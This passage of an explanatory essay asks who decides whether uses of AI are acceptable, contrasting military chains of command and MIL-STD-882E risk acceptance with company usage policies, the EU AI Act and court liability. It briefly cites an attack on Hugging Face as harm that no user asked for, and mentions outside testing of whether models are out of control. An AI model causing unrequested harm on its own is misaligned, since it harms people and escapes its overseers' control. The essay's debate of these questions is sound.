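A soldier who fires a missile belongs to a chain of command, and a lawyer should already have examined whether the missile and its intended use are lawful. A public AI model has millions of users with no common superior. Outside assessors such as METR study whether a model is dangerous or out of control, but their role doesn't include deciding whether an intended use is acceptable. A model could pass every safety test and still be extremely good at a questionable use, such as writing a different political message for every voter.

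For now, AI companies mostly answer such questions in their own usage policies. Khlaaf and West object that this gives technologists a decision that belongs to the public. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. MIL-STD-882E partly separates these tasks, because engineers assess the risk and a named official accepts it. An AI company may do both, and it also earns money from the product.

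A reasonable reply is that nobody reviews the intended effects of a laptop either. Legislatures ban fraud, and courts punish people who commit it, whatever tool they use. The European Union's AI Act similarly prohibits some uses of AI. For most everyday uses, this is better than requiring a government office to approve each one in advance, because the harm is limited and someone can be held responsible for it.

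The reply is weaker when the harm is too great to repair, or when no user asked for it, as with the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), researchers had spent years urging governments to ensure that AI companies had adequate controls, but officials often dismissed the danger as hypothetical.

The military's arrangements also have gaps. The Minab school strike went through a chain of command, and the Pentagon's special reviews of autonomous weapons do not cover software that only recommends targets. The AI Now Institute points out that commercial and military AI models are not properly separated. The same model may help a student write an essay and help an officer with a list of targets. A weapons reviewer may never examine it.
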